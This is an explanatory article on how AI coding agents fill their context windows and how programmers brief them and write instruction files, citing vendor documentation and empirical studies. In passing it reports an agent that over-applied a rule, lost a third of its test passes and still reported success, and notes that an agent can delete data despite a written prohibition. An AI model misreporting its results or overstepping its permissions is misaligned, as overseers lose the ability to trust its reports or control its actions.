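# Managing what an AI coding agent sees: the human skill and what automated tools do to it

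## What is in an agent's context window and who decides

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. After a programmer types a request, the agent may work for minutes or hours before reporting back.

The model can use only its training and the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. Beyond its training, it has no other information about the project, what the programmer wants or what it did ten minutes ago. A person or a tool therefore has to decide what to add to the window, what to keep and what to remove, which is called context management. Programmers have come to regard this as a skill, but the companies that make agents are automating large parts of it. It is an open question whether people who no longer do this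 work themselves can still supervise an agent well. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of this skill directly. The indirect evidence comes from experiments on agents, surveys of the files that programmers write for them, and tests of how well people understand code that an AI wrote.

### Tokens and the agent loop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a context window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the company's other recent models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for that model. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. The model's output also counts toward the limit, so GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which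 leaves 128,000 for output.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the window fills when a programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, a few facts about the machine and, at the end, the request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the programmer or a tool call, such as a request to print the README. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, which ends the turn. In Bolin's example, the programmer then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed.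 The harness adds the complaint to the end of the prompt and sends it to the model with everything that came before.

The basic loop never removes anything from the context, so a wrong guess at step 3 is still in the text the model reads at step 40.

Because the harness resends the earlier text at each step, the total volume sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin acknowledges. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the window holds 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000, or about 5 million. Caching keeps the price down. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the server can reuse its earlier computation for that part. The cached text still takes up room in the window, though, and editing it would spoil the cache. So if the working directory changes mid-session, Codex adds a message with the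 new directory and leaves the old message unchanged. The model then receives both messages and has to infer that the later one is current.

### What fills the window

Partway through a session, the window typically holds the system prompt (the maker's instructions to the model), tool descriptions, the project's instruction files, the programmer's request, files the model has read, command output, and all earlier turns of the conversation. An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads into every session.

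Anthropic's *Explore the context window* puts token counts on these items in a simulated session with Claude Code. A programmer asks for a fix to a login bug, then for some research and a second fix, and finally looks over the changed files and commits them. Anthropic labels the counts illustrative. Sorting them by who or what put each item into the window gives this budget:

| Item | Tokens | Who or what put it there | What the programmer sees |
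|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and details of the machine | 4,480 | harness | nothing |
| Names of tools, one-line descriptions of skills | 570 | harness | nothing |
| Instruction files | 2,120 | harness | nothing |
| The model's notes from earlier sessions | 680 | harness | nothing |
| Rules for particular folders or file types | 670 | harness | a one-line notice |
| Reports from a formatting script | 220 | harness | nothing |
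| Source files | 6,900 | model | one line per file |
| Search results and test output | 1,800 | model | a brief mention |
| A helper agent's task and findings | 500 | model | a brief mention |
| The model's explanations and edits | 3,400 | model | everything |
| Two typed requests | 85 | programmer | everything |
| A status command and its output | 180 | programmer | everything |
| Stored instructions for committing code | 620 | programmer | a brief mention |
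| Total | 22,225 | | |

The programmer deliberately added 4% of this text, while the harness accounted for 39% and the model for 57%. These shares somewhat understate the programmer's influence, because people usually write the instruction files and rules (2,790 tokens here) ahead of time, and one well-chosen sentence in a request can determine which files the model opens. The last column probably matters more for supervision, since only about a sixth of the text appears in full on the programmer's screen. Someone who wants to know why the agent did something odd may have to inspect the context window, for instance with Claude Code's `/context` command, which breaks down what is occupying it.

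The whole session takes up about 2% of a million-token window. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that Claude Code by default summarises the conversation on its own at about 967,000 tokens. The login fix took some 11,800 tokens, so around eighty such fixes would fit before that happens. Real work can fill the window much faster. Anthropic's *Best practices* puts a single debugging session at up to tens of thousands of tokens. Models make more mistakes as the window fills.

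### The three deciders

*Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the ways of loading context by whether a person, the model or the agent software decides to load it. The software "decides" only in a loose sense, because it follows rules that its makers or users wrote.

A person can decide what enters the context window by typing a request, naming a file, pasting an error message or invoking a stored set of instructions. This method gives the person the most control and is the least automated.

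The model decides by choosing what to read. To fix failing tests, Claude Code might run them, read the errors, then search for the relevant files and open them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to leave that choice to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* supports this approach because file names take up little of the window, and a model that opens files as it needs them doesn't depend on an index that may be out of date. But it also says that searching is slower than retrieving prepared material, and that a model without good guidance can fill its window with dead ends. Nobody can be sure that the model will load something when a person would expect it to, and *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* treats that uncertainty as part of letting an agent run unsupervised.

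The harness selects content by fixed rules. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file at the start of every session. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's saved notes, whichever comes first, and inserts a notice when a file the model has read changes on disk. These rules are predictable, but they don't account for importance, so line 201 of the notes is left out at the start even if it matters to the task.

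Decisions about what stays in an agent's context can pass from the programmer to the harness, and then partly to the model. Compaction, which replaces a long session history with a shorter summary, began in OpenAI's Codex as a command that the programmer had to type. Bolin reports that the harness now runs it automatically past a set number of tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement for its newest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a feature, at first an experimental option, that lets the model keep its own notes as each window fills up and search earlier windows for whatever the notes left out. Anthropic expects people to do progressively less curation as models improve, though this is a vendor's forecast.

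The model may not act on text as intended, no matter who loaded it. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* warns of an "illusion of control", because an instruction in the context window makes a behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it.

A person still has a good many controls. These are the main ones in Claude Code, and other agents have similar ones:

- Clearing, with the command `/clear`, wipes the conversation and leaves the instruction files available; Anthropic's *Models, usage, limits in Claude Code* rates it the most effective single lever for both quality and cost.
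- Compacting, with `/compact`, swaps the conversation for a short summary, and Anthropic's *Explore the context window* suggests adding a few words on what the summary should keep.
- A subagent is a helper that works in a window of its own and hands back only its findings, so that in the simulated session it read 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420.
- A skill is a stored set of instructions that normally sits in the window as a one-line description until a task calls for the full text.
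- Memory files hold notes that outlast a session, some from the programmer and some from the model, and the harness loads them the next time.

### "Context engineering" and "context rot"

The phrase "context engineering" spread in June 2025. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote that it was a better description than "prompt engineering" of the core skill, which is giving a model everything it needs for a task to be plausibly solvable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected both posts and predicted that the term would last. He argued that newcomers would guess its meaning roughly right, whereas most people had come to hear "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot. The Manning book *Context Engineering* credits Lütke with coining the term on 19 June, but it may be older, since Willison wrote only that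 it had begun to gain traction.

"Context rot" dates from the same month and now has two meanings. In an earlier post, Willison (2025) quoted a Hacker News user who suggested the phrase for the way output gets worse as a session grows, especially one full of distractions and dead ends. The user saw this begin at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5, a Google model of the time, and worked around it by manually making summaries and feeding them to new sessions. Anthropic's documentation uses the phrase in this sense. A year later, Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, extended it to instruction files that no longer match the code, such as a CLAUDE.md that names a function removed in a later rewrite. They acknowledge the older sense in a footnote. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) credits them with the name and defines it as "stale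 context".

Context bloat is material in the window that doesn't help the task and makes the agent less accurate, slower or more expensive. Stale context is information that was once correct but no longer matches the code or the user's wishes. Starting a fresh session clears accumulated bloat, but it doesn't fix an outdated instruction file, because the harness loads the same file again.

### The six tasks

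For the person, context management comes down to six tasks. Tools already do part of most of them.

1. Brief the agent: before it starts, give it the goal, the limits and whatever else it cannot find out for itself. Claude Code can interview the programmer and turn the answers into a written specification.
2. Instruct: write the standing instructions that every session will load. The command `/init` drafts a first version from the project's files.
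3. Prune: keep unhelpful material out of the window and remove what has piled up. Subagents and automatic compaction do some of this.
4. Refresh: find information that has gone out of date and correct it. Treude and Baltes show that an existing documentation checker can spot names in instruction files that have vanished from the code.
5. Check summaries: compare what an automatic summary kept with what the work still needs. Claude Code writes its summary without displaying it in the terminal, so a programmer has to make a point of looking.
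6. Keep records: write down decisions, failed attempts and open questions so that the next session, or the next person, can pick up the work. Claude Code's automatic memory and GPT-6 Astra's notes are records that the model keeps for itself.

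## Briefing the agent before it starts

A brief is the text a programmer gives an agent about one task. Instructions meant to outlast the task go in an instruction file. A brief may be only a sentence or two, but it contains information the agent can't get any other way, such as what the programmer wants done.

OpenAI recommends that a request to Codex contain a goal, the relevant context, the constraints, and a "done when" condition such as a passing test. "Context" could mean a description of the problem or a list of files, and it helps to consider the two separately. The programmer then needs to work out what is happening now, what should happen instead, what must not change, which files matter, and how to tell when the work is finished.

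### A bug report and two briefs

Imagine a company whose software lets shops download their orders month by month. Its support desk passes on this report:

> Export is broken AGAIN. A shop owner in Chicago downloaded her March orders and the last few are missing. She's furious and says it happened last year too (ticket 412?). She uses Safari on a Mac. Can somebody look at this today?

A poor brief would be "Some orders are missing from the monthly export. Please fix." A capable agent will probably find something to change. The trouble is that several different changes would fit that sentence, and some of them would do damage. After ten minutes of looking into it, the programmer could write this instead:

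| Part | Line in the good brief | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The monthly export puts some late orders in the wrong month. Order 8841, placed in Chicago at 20:30 on 31 March, is in the April file. | The agent hunts for deleted orders, or repairs some other fault and reports success. |
| Goal | Each order should appear once, in the month when it was placed by the shop's local time. | The agent widens the March date range, and order 8841 turns up in both files. |
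| Must not change | Keep the stored times in UTC, because the tax reports rely on them. Keep the file's columns. | The agent converts the stored times to local time, which repairs the export and breaks the tax reports. |
| Files | Start with `export/monthly.py`. I think it uses UTC for the start and end of the month, but check that first. | The agent reads half the order system before finding the right place, or trusts a guess that turns out to be wrong. |
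| Done | Add a test with order 8841 that fails before the fix and passes after it, and one for a shop in Tokyo. Run all the export tests and show me the results. | The agent stops when the code looks right, or shifts every shop by Chicago's offset. |

The good brief leaves out the browser, the owner's mood and the ticket number. If ticket 412 contains a clue, the programmer should copy it into the brief, because with only the ticket number, the agent has to work out which part of the old ticket matters.

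### Which details help most

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) tested some of these choices in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*. They took 441 real bug reports from open-source projects, labelled the kinds of information in each, and ran a simple agent on them with three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. A repair counted as a success if it passed the tests that came with the bug. They then picked the 65 reports that contained every main kind of information, deleted one kind or a combination of kinds at a time, and ran the agent again, for 4,680 runs in all.

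The results are odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a ratio below 1 means deleting the information lowered the odds. The last column below applies each ratio to a bug that the agent would fix 65% of the time with the full report, a rate close to the average across all runs.

| Deleted from the report | Odds ratio | Chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|
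| Nothing | 1.00 | 65% |
| Summary | 1.15 | 68% |
| Observed behaviour | 0.87 | 62% |
| Steps to reproduce and expected behaviour | 0.82 | 60% |
| Location of the bug | 0.78 | 59% |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 55% |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 44% |
| Location, suggested fix, steps and expected behaviour | 0.38 | 41% |

Only the last three drops are statistically significant. The clues seem to substitute for one another, in that an agent given a likely fix can usually find the location itself, and the biggest loss comes when it has neither. The suggested fix needn't be code. Across all 441 reports, the odds of success were roughly three times as high when the report described a fix in words, and four times as high when it gave one as code. Agents did worse with longer reports and with reports that pointed to outside material, though both features may simply be signs of messier bugs.

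In the export brief, then, the line with the best evidence behind it is the programmer's guess about UTC.

In *Asking What Matters* (2026), removing information from 700 issues cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, and error information had the closest tie to success. Yet deleting the observed behaviour made little difference in the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, probably because their agent still had a location and a suggested fix to go on. An error message matters much more when it is the only clue. People also tend to leave out the wrong things. A third of the naturally vague issues in *Asking What Matters* lacked any error information.

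Stronger models may need fewer than the three clues Bruno and colleagues used. Their experiment also had no category for constraints or for a definition of done, so the support for including those two lines comes only from vendors' advice and developers' reported experience.

### What to supply and what to let the agent find

A reasonable rule is to include in the brief whatever the project's files don't contain. The brief has to state that orders are assigned to months by the shop's local time, because no file records that decision. It can omit the programming language and the location of existing tests, which the agent can find itself.

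The balance has shifted towards supplying less. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and saw no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations. It did so partly because instructions from different places had begun to clash. A single request might contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". This is a vendor's report about general rules, so it doesn't contradict the finding that clues about a specific bug help. Anthropic still recommends supplying reference material, preferably as code. A detailed test suite can serve as a specification, and an HTML mock-up of a page generally works better than a description or a screenshot.

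Often the programmer can't tell what the agent is missing. An easy way to find out is to ask for a plan before any code changes. If the plan for the export bug includes "convert stored times to local time", the programmer learns that the brief needs a line about the tax reports. Anthropic recommends a plan when the approach is uncertain, the change touches several files or the code is unfamiliar, and suggests skipping it when one sentence could describe the whole change.

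### How much detail is enough

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents and sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits and general instructions before handing over any task, for instance a list of things the agent may never delete.
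- Co-planning is working out the task with the agent: drafting a plan, splitting the work into small pieces that can be tested separately, sometimes writing the crucial few lines oneself.
- Real-time monitoring is watching the agent work and stepping in.
- Post hoc review is checking and correcting the result.

Briefing falls mostly under co-planning, where the developers had trouble judging how much to say. One told agents to use Python even when the project was obviously in Python. Another had the opposite problem, saying, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." In this developer's example, an agent given only a route from X to Y with a stop at T will build in that stop, while an experienced programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable. The developers couldn't always know in advance how much guidance a task needed, or when giving it would take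 more effort than the agent saved.

Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked tended to skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent after it had gone wrong didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

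That leaves developers relying mostly on the brief and the final review, which are not fully independent. At review, several developers treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. If the plan or the tests were based on a mistaken brief, such a review will probably miss the mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents can now take on much longer tasks, so skipping the monitoring would be riskier. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. The study is good evidence of what heavy users found difficult, but weak evidence of how common each habit is.

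### Expertise and results

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Most of what goes into a brief is this kind of planning.

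The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Claude typically took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and about twelve after one from an expert. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained some hard evidence, such as a commit or a passing test. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%, so most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

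Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

How much we can learn about expertise from this depends on how the model rated it. The rating was based on three signals: how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. A good brief consists of precise directions and requests for checks, so someone who knew nothing about time zones but pasted in a colleague's export brief would probably get a high rating. Who corrects whom depends on how the session goes, so a session that went wrong for some other reason could lower the rating too. The verdict on success came from the same transcript, so some link between rated expertise and success would appear even if knowledge made no difference.

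Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month, subject and estimated value, from people in the same broad occupation group. This partly deals with the possibility that experts choose easier tasks, but it can't separate knowledge from good instructions. Requiring hard evidence of success, such as a commit, helps more, because whether a commit exists doesn't depend on how generously the transcript is read. But a user's explicit confirmation also counts as evidence, and some people are more likely than others to say they got what they wanted.

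One comparison in the analysis groups users by occupation instead of using the three signals. A model inferred each occupation from things like project files and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, a far smaller gap than the one between novices and experts. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than a background in coding. That may be right, but the gap could also be smaller because this measure doesn't depend on the user's instructions. Occupation is too different from expertise for the comparison to show which explanation is correct.

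Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) provide a better check in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, because they tested people's knowledge outside the session. They gave 100 students tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning. The students also built or extended three small web applications by prompting a Claude model, without seeing the code, and a grader scored the results blind. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the scores correlated with computer science knowledge at 0.39 and with writing at 0.29. Together, the two accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. After the researchers allowed for general reasoning, the correlation with computer science was still statistically significant (0.28), but the correlation with writing was not (0.19).

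So knowledge does seem to help, and the objection can't explain the whole gap that Anthropic found, though it could explain a good part of it. The students' test covered computer science, not the subject an application is about, and small web applications are very different from a large existing codebase. Students who said they used language models more often also did somewhat worse, so frequent use doesn't guarantee skill at directing them.

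Neither study measured whether people could manage a context window, and someone can know a subject well without having that skill at all. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who catches the case it gets wrong. That accountant may not know that an old test log is still taking up room in the window, or that it would be wise to clear the session before starting the next script. Briefing takes knowledge of the subject to say what matters and some understanding of the agent to see what it lacks. If it depends mostly on knowledge of the subject, automating the rest of context management may harm supervisors' abilities less than the worry about deskilling suggests. We can't tell from Anthropic's ratings whether it does, because they combine that knowledge with skill at giving instructions.

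### How users brief and correct agents in practice

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public projects who agreed to share their logs. The September 2026 release covers more than 700 projects and 229,000 prompts, and about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. So a programmer who leaves something out can't count on the agent to ask about it. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. Including the turns they interrupted raises the figure to 50.2%.

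Baumann and colleagues count it as a correction when a user supplies missing information, changes their mind or points out the agent's error, so the corrections don't show that half of all briefs were bad. Their labels for whole sessions suggest that most users knew what they wanted. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. "Vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent, were less common. "Mind changers", who switch goals partway, made up at most 8% of sessions.

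These labels are rough. A language model assigned them, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a user was objecting. The sample leans towards early adopters, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. It probably also leaves out sessions whose output the user threw away entirely, which may include some of the worst briefs.

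The timing of interruptions comes from the logs and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan, although this step made up only 0.1% of all actions. Claude Code asks for approval at that point, so these users were apparently reading the plan and stopping the agent before it changed any code. Half of all Claude Code turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, which fits the suggestion by Dhanorkar and colleagues that developers rarely watch the agent because there is little time to.

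The rate of objections also varied with the kind of work, reaching 74% for prompts about the visible parts of an application, such as layout and buttons. People may find it hard to describe how a page should look until they have seen a version they don't like, so a mock-up is probably a better brief for this work than more written instructions.

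## Writing instructions that every session will load

An instruction file applies to every task in the project, including ones nobody has thought of yet. By default, a language model keeps no memory from one session to the next (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2025), so without a file programmers would have to type the same facts into every brief.

The author has a free hand. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, notes on behalf of the Agentic AI Foundation that the official guidance requires no particular sections. Two questions settle most cases: would the agent go wrong without this line, and could it find this out alone? Here they are applied to some lines that the company with the export bug might consider:

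| Possible line | Would the agent go wrong without it? | Could it find this out alone? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep stored times in UTC, because the tax reports rely on them. | Yes, it might convert them to fix an export | Not reliably; the code may not show the reason | Keep |
| The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Run only the tests for the part you changed. | It would waste a lot of time | Only by running the suite | Keep |
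| This project is written in Python. | No | Yes | Delete |
| Write secure, high-quality code. | No, the line asks for nothing in particular | Does not apply | Delete, or name the practice |
| Indent with four spaces. | Sometimes | Yes, from the existing code | Leave to a formatting program |
| Order 8841 is in the wrong monthly file. | Only on this task | No | Put it in the brief |

People aren't good at guessing when a model will go wrong. Deleting the line and testing the agent on a few typical tasks is more reliable. Each task needs several runs because the same agent can succeed on one and fail on the next.

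A badly worded line in an instruction file can also do harm in every session. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four agents the same rules file. One line, about idempotency keys (labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice), gave webhooks and payment calls as examples. Another told agents to take the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex then applied the line about keys to parts of the program that the task hadn't named. It had passed all the hidden tests with a neutral file, but with this one its pass rate fell by a third, and it still reported success. The pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex's reading was defensible, but a programmer who had tried the file only with Claude Code would probably have thought the wording was fine.

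### What developers write

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source repositories (projects' stored code and its history) in *Agent READMEs*. The median file had 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. One project had only 21 lines of instructions, while another had 329 lines in 74 sections. Of the files the researchers analysed for content, about 76% covered testing, 71% implementation details and 68% architecture, but only about 15% covered security or performance.

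Such files were still rare in older, well-known projects. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026) found them in only 466 of 10,000 projects. In the 155 AGENTS.md files they examined more closely, the most common headings concerned coding conventions (50), contributing to the project (48) and architecture (47). Only six concerned security. Some projects might check security with other tools, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean they neglect it.

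Mohsenimofidi and colleagues also read the 50 sections on conventions and found five styles of writing. Some lines describe what the project does, some tell the agent what to do, and some forbid things. Others give a reason, or apply only under a condition, such as "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs." They didn't test which style works best, but a condition would have made the line about idempotency keys harder to over-apply, and a reason helps a later reader judge whether a rule is out of date.

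Some kinds of rules that developers consider important are rare in their rule files. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, split the rule files of 83 projects into 7,310 separate rules, sorted them into 25 kinds and asked 99 practitioners to rate the importance of each kind from 1 to 5. System architecture had the highest rating, 4.25, but made up only 2.7% of the rules. Rules about how the AI should manage its context scored 4.17 and made up 1.8%. Workflow conventions, such as running the tests before a commit, were the largest kind at 9.3% of the rules, but their rating was in the bottom quarter.

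This mismatch is probably less serious than it sounds. All 25 averages lay between 3.6 and 4.25, and no kind departed from the overall trend by a statistically significant amount. Counting rules also favours topics that need many small rules, whereas a single sentence can describe an architecture. An agent can often work out the architecture from the code but has to be told that the team wants tests run before every commit, so a good file might well contain more about the less important subject.

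Another explanation, from Cai and colleagues, is that rule files grow out of daily annoyances. In their survey, 48% of respondents add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. A misplaced file is quicker to notice than poor structure and easier to address in a short instruction.

### Four trials

Four research groups tested whether the files help:

- In Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Codex worked on 124 small pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 10 repositories, with and without the project's own file.
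- The trial with the most agents is by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. Of their 438 tasks, 300 came from popular projects that had no instruction file and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written one.
- Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 were the agents for Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, a smaller experiment on 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs of each.
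- Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, used a small Qwen model both to write the files and to do the 500 tasks.

"Success" below is the share of tasks where the agent's code passed the tests that the researchers ran afterwards.

| Trial | Who wrote the file | Result compared with no file |
|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | developers | median time down 29%; success not measured |
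| Gloaguen and colleagues, lesser-known projects | developers | success up 2.4 points (not significant); cost up 19% on average |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, both sets | the agent | success down 0.5 points in popular projects and 2 in the others (not significant); cost up 20–23% |
| Khatri | developers | success up 2 points with Claude Code and down 2 with Codex (not significant) |
| Shepard and Albrecht, first draft | a program and a model | success up 2.8 points, from 25.5% |
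| Shepard and Albrecht, refined file | the same model, after testing | success up 7.5 points, to 33.0% |

Agents followed the instruction files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, so ignored instructions don't explain the extra cost it found. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file present, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. Descriptions of the project didn't help. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated, yet agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without an instruction file. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it again, although the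 harness had already put the text in its context window.

Khatri's figures amount to one extra success in 45 runs for Claude Code and one fewer in 51 for Codex. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Khatri found that in the runs that nearly succeeded, the agents usually lacked skill rather than information. In one, the task required refreshing a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure, a mistake that no general description of the project would have prevented.

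One line in Khatri's experiment does seem to have helped. The file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. Codex showed no similar reduction.

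Shepard and Albrecht found the only clear gain in success. They started from a short file that combined facts extracted from the code by a program with general advice from a model, and then improved it in rounds:

1. The model invents ten bugs that the project might have.
2. It tries to fix each bug in a single reply, with the current file in view.
3. It judges each attempt and suggests changes to the file.
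4. A program applies up to five changes and trims the file to 3,000 characters.

After three to five rounds, the refined file helped mainly by getting the agent to produce code that the tests could run on, which it did in 56% of tasks, up from 42% with no file. About 59% of those attempts were correct, roughly the same share as without the file.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial measured. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens. They also checked a sample of 50 outputs, but only to confirm that they were real attempts. An agent that finishes sooner may have gone straight to the right place or tested less.

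Lulla and colleagues found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost. Khatri suspects the difference comes from how each experiment put the file into the agent's context, not from any change in what the agent could do. The choice of agent probably isn't the reason, because both studies ran Codex with models from the GPT-5.2 family. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Codex cost $0.54 per task with the developers' file and $0.38 without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The choice of files may matter more. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, so their sample leaves out many thin or odd files.

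The quality of the brief probably matters too, because an instruction file has less to add when the brief is already detailed. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each of the 138 tasks from lesser-known projects as a detailed description with steps to reproduce, expected behaviour and a specification. Lulla and colleagues also generated a full description of each task. Everyday briefs are often much vaguer, and none of the four trials varied the quality of the brief.

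The gain Shepard and Albrecht found may depend on their model being weak. It had a context window of 16,000 tokens, less than 2% of what current agents have. Nearly half of the lines the procedure added were general habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and stronger agents often do this unprompted. The refined files also didn't transfer to a different small model. Its success rate fell to 13%, from 28% with no file, largely because it wrote about what it would do instead of running commands.

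Tests also miss much of what instruction files are for. An agent can pass every test while putting a file in the wrong folder or ignoring the team's format for commit messages. Cai and colleagues measured compliance more directly by checking whether code followed 160 rules in the commits before and after someone added or changed each rule. Compliance rose from 49% to 72%, but developers may have corrected the code by hand at the same time, which would explain why compliance was highest in the commit that changed the rule. Gloaguen and colleagues' controlled comparison of tool use is better evidence that agents follow specific instructions.

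So a specific, unusual instruction is likely to change what the agent does, but a general description of the project probably won't make a capable agent succeed more often.

One developer's experience also supports this. In *Vibing Drupal*, Rockowitz describes moving to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, deleting the old AGENTS.md and a folder of skills, and starting again. Rockowitz saw no significant decline in code quality after removing a set of best practices for Drupal, a system for building websites. This is an impression, with no measurements to support it. Rockowitz still thinks older and cheaper models need the extra instructions.

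The new AGENTS.md has a few rules that Rockowitz expects to keep permanently. The agent must label its commits and comments as AI-assisted and let Rockowitz review everything before it goes out. Both rules easily pass the two-question test, because no model, however capable, could infer these preferences from the code.

### Rules that run as code

A programmer can also turn a rule into an automatic check, which takes up no room in the agent's window until the agent breaks the rule. Suppose the instruction file says to list a file's imports in alphabetical order. The agent will probably do so, but it may not, especially late in a long session. The programmer could instead set up a linter, a program that scans code for style faults and likely mistakes, to run before every commit. If the imports are out of order, the commit fails and the error message enters the agent's window, so the agent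 can sort them and try again.

Cai and colleagues recommend leaving formatting and syntax to such programs and saving the instruction file for matters that take judgement, such as business rules and architecture. They didn't test this advice, but one of their figures gives a rough idea of how many rules it could apply to. Of 1,077 rules that had some recorded change, a simple script could check 281, about a quarter, without false alarms. This strict standard excludes rules like "prefer the simpler design", which no script can check, but it also excludes any rule that can only be checked by running the program. An ordinary test could cover some of those, such as a rule that new users must confirm their email address.

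The case for checks is strongest where a mistake would be serious. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's abilities. An agent with the password to a database can still delete the data after reading a line that forbids it. By the same reasoning, human approval provides protection only if a refusal stops the action. Khatri followed this principle in the experiment by removing the passwords, cutting off access to GitHub and blocking the commands for committing and pushing, to keep the agents from publishing code by accident. Rockowitz's rule about reviewing commits would be safer as a permission setting for the same reason.

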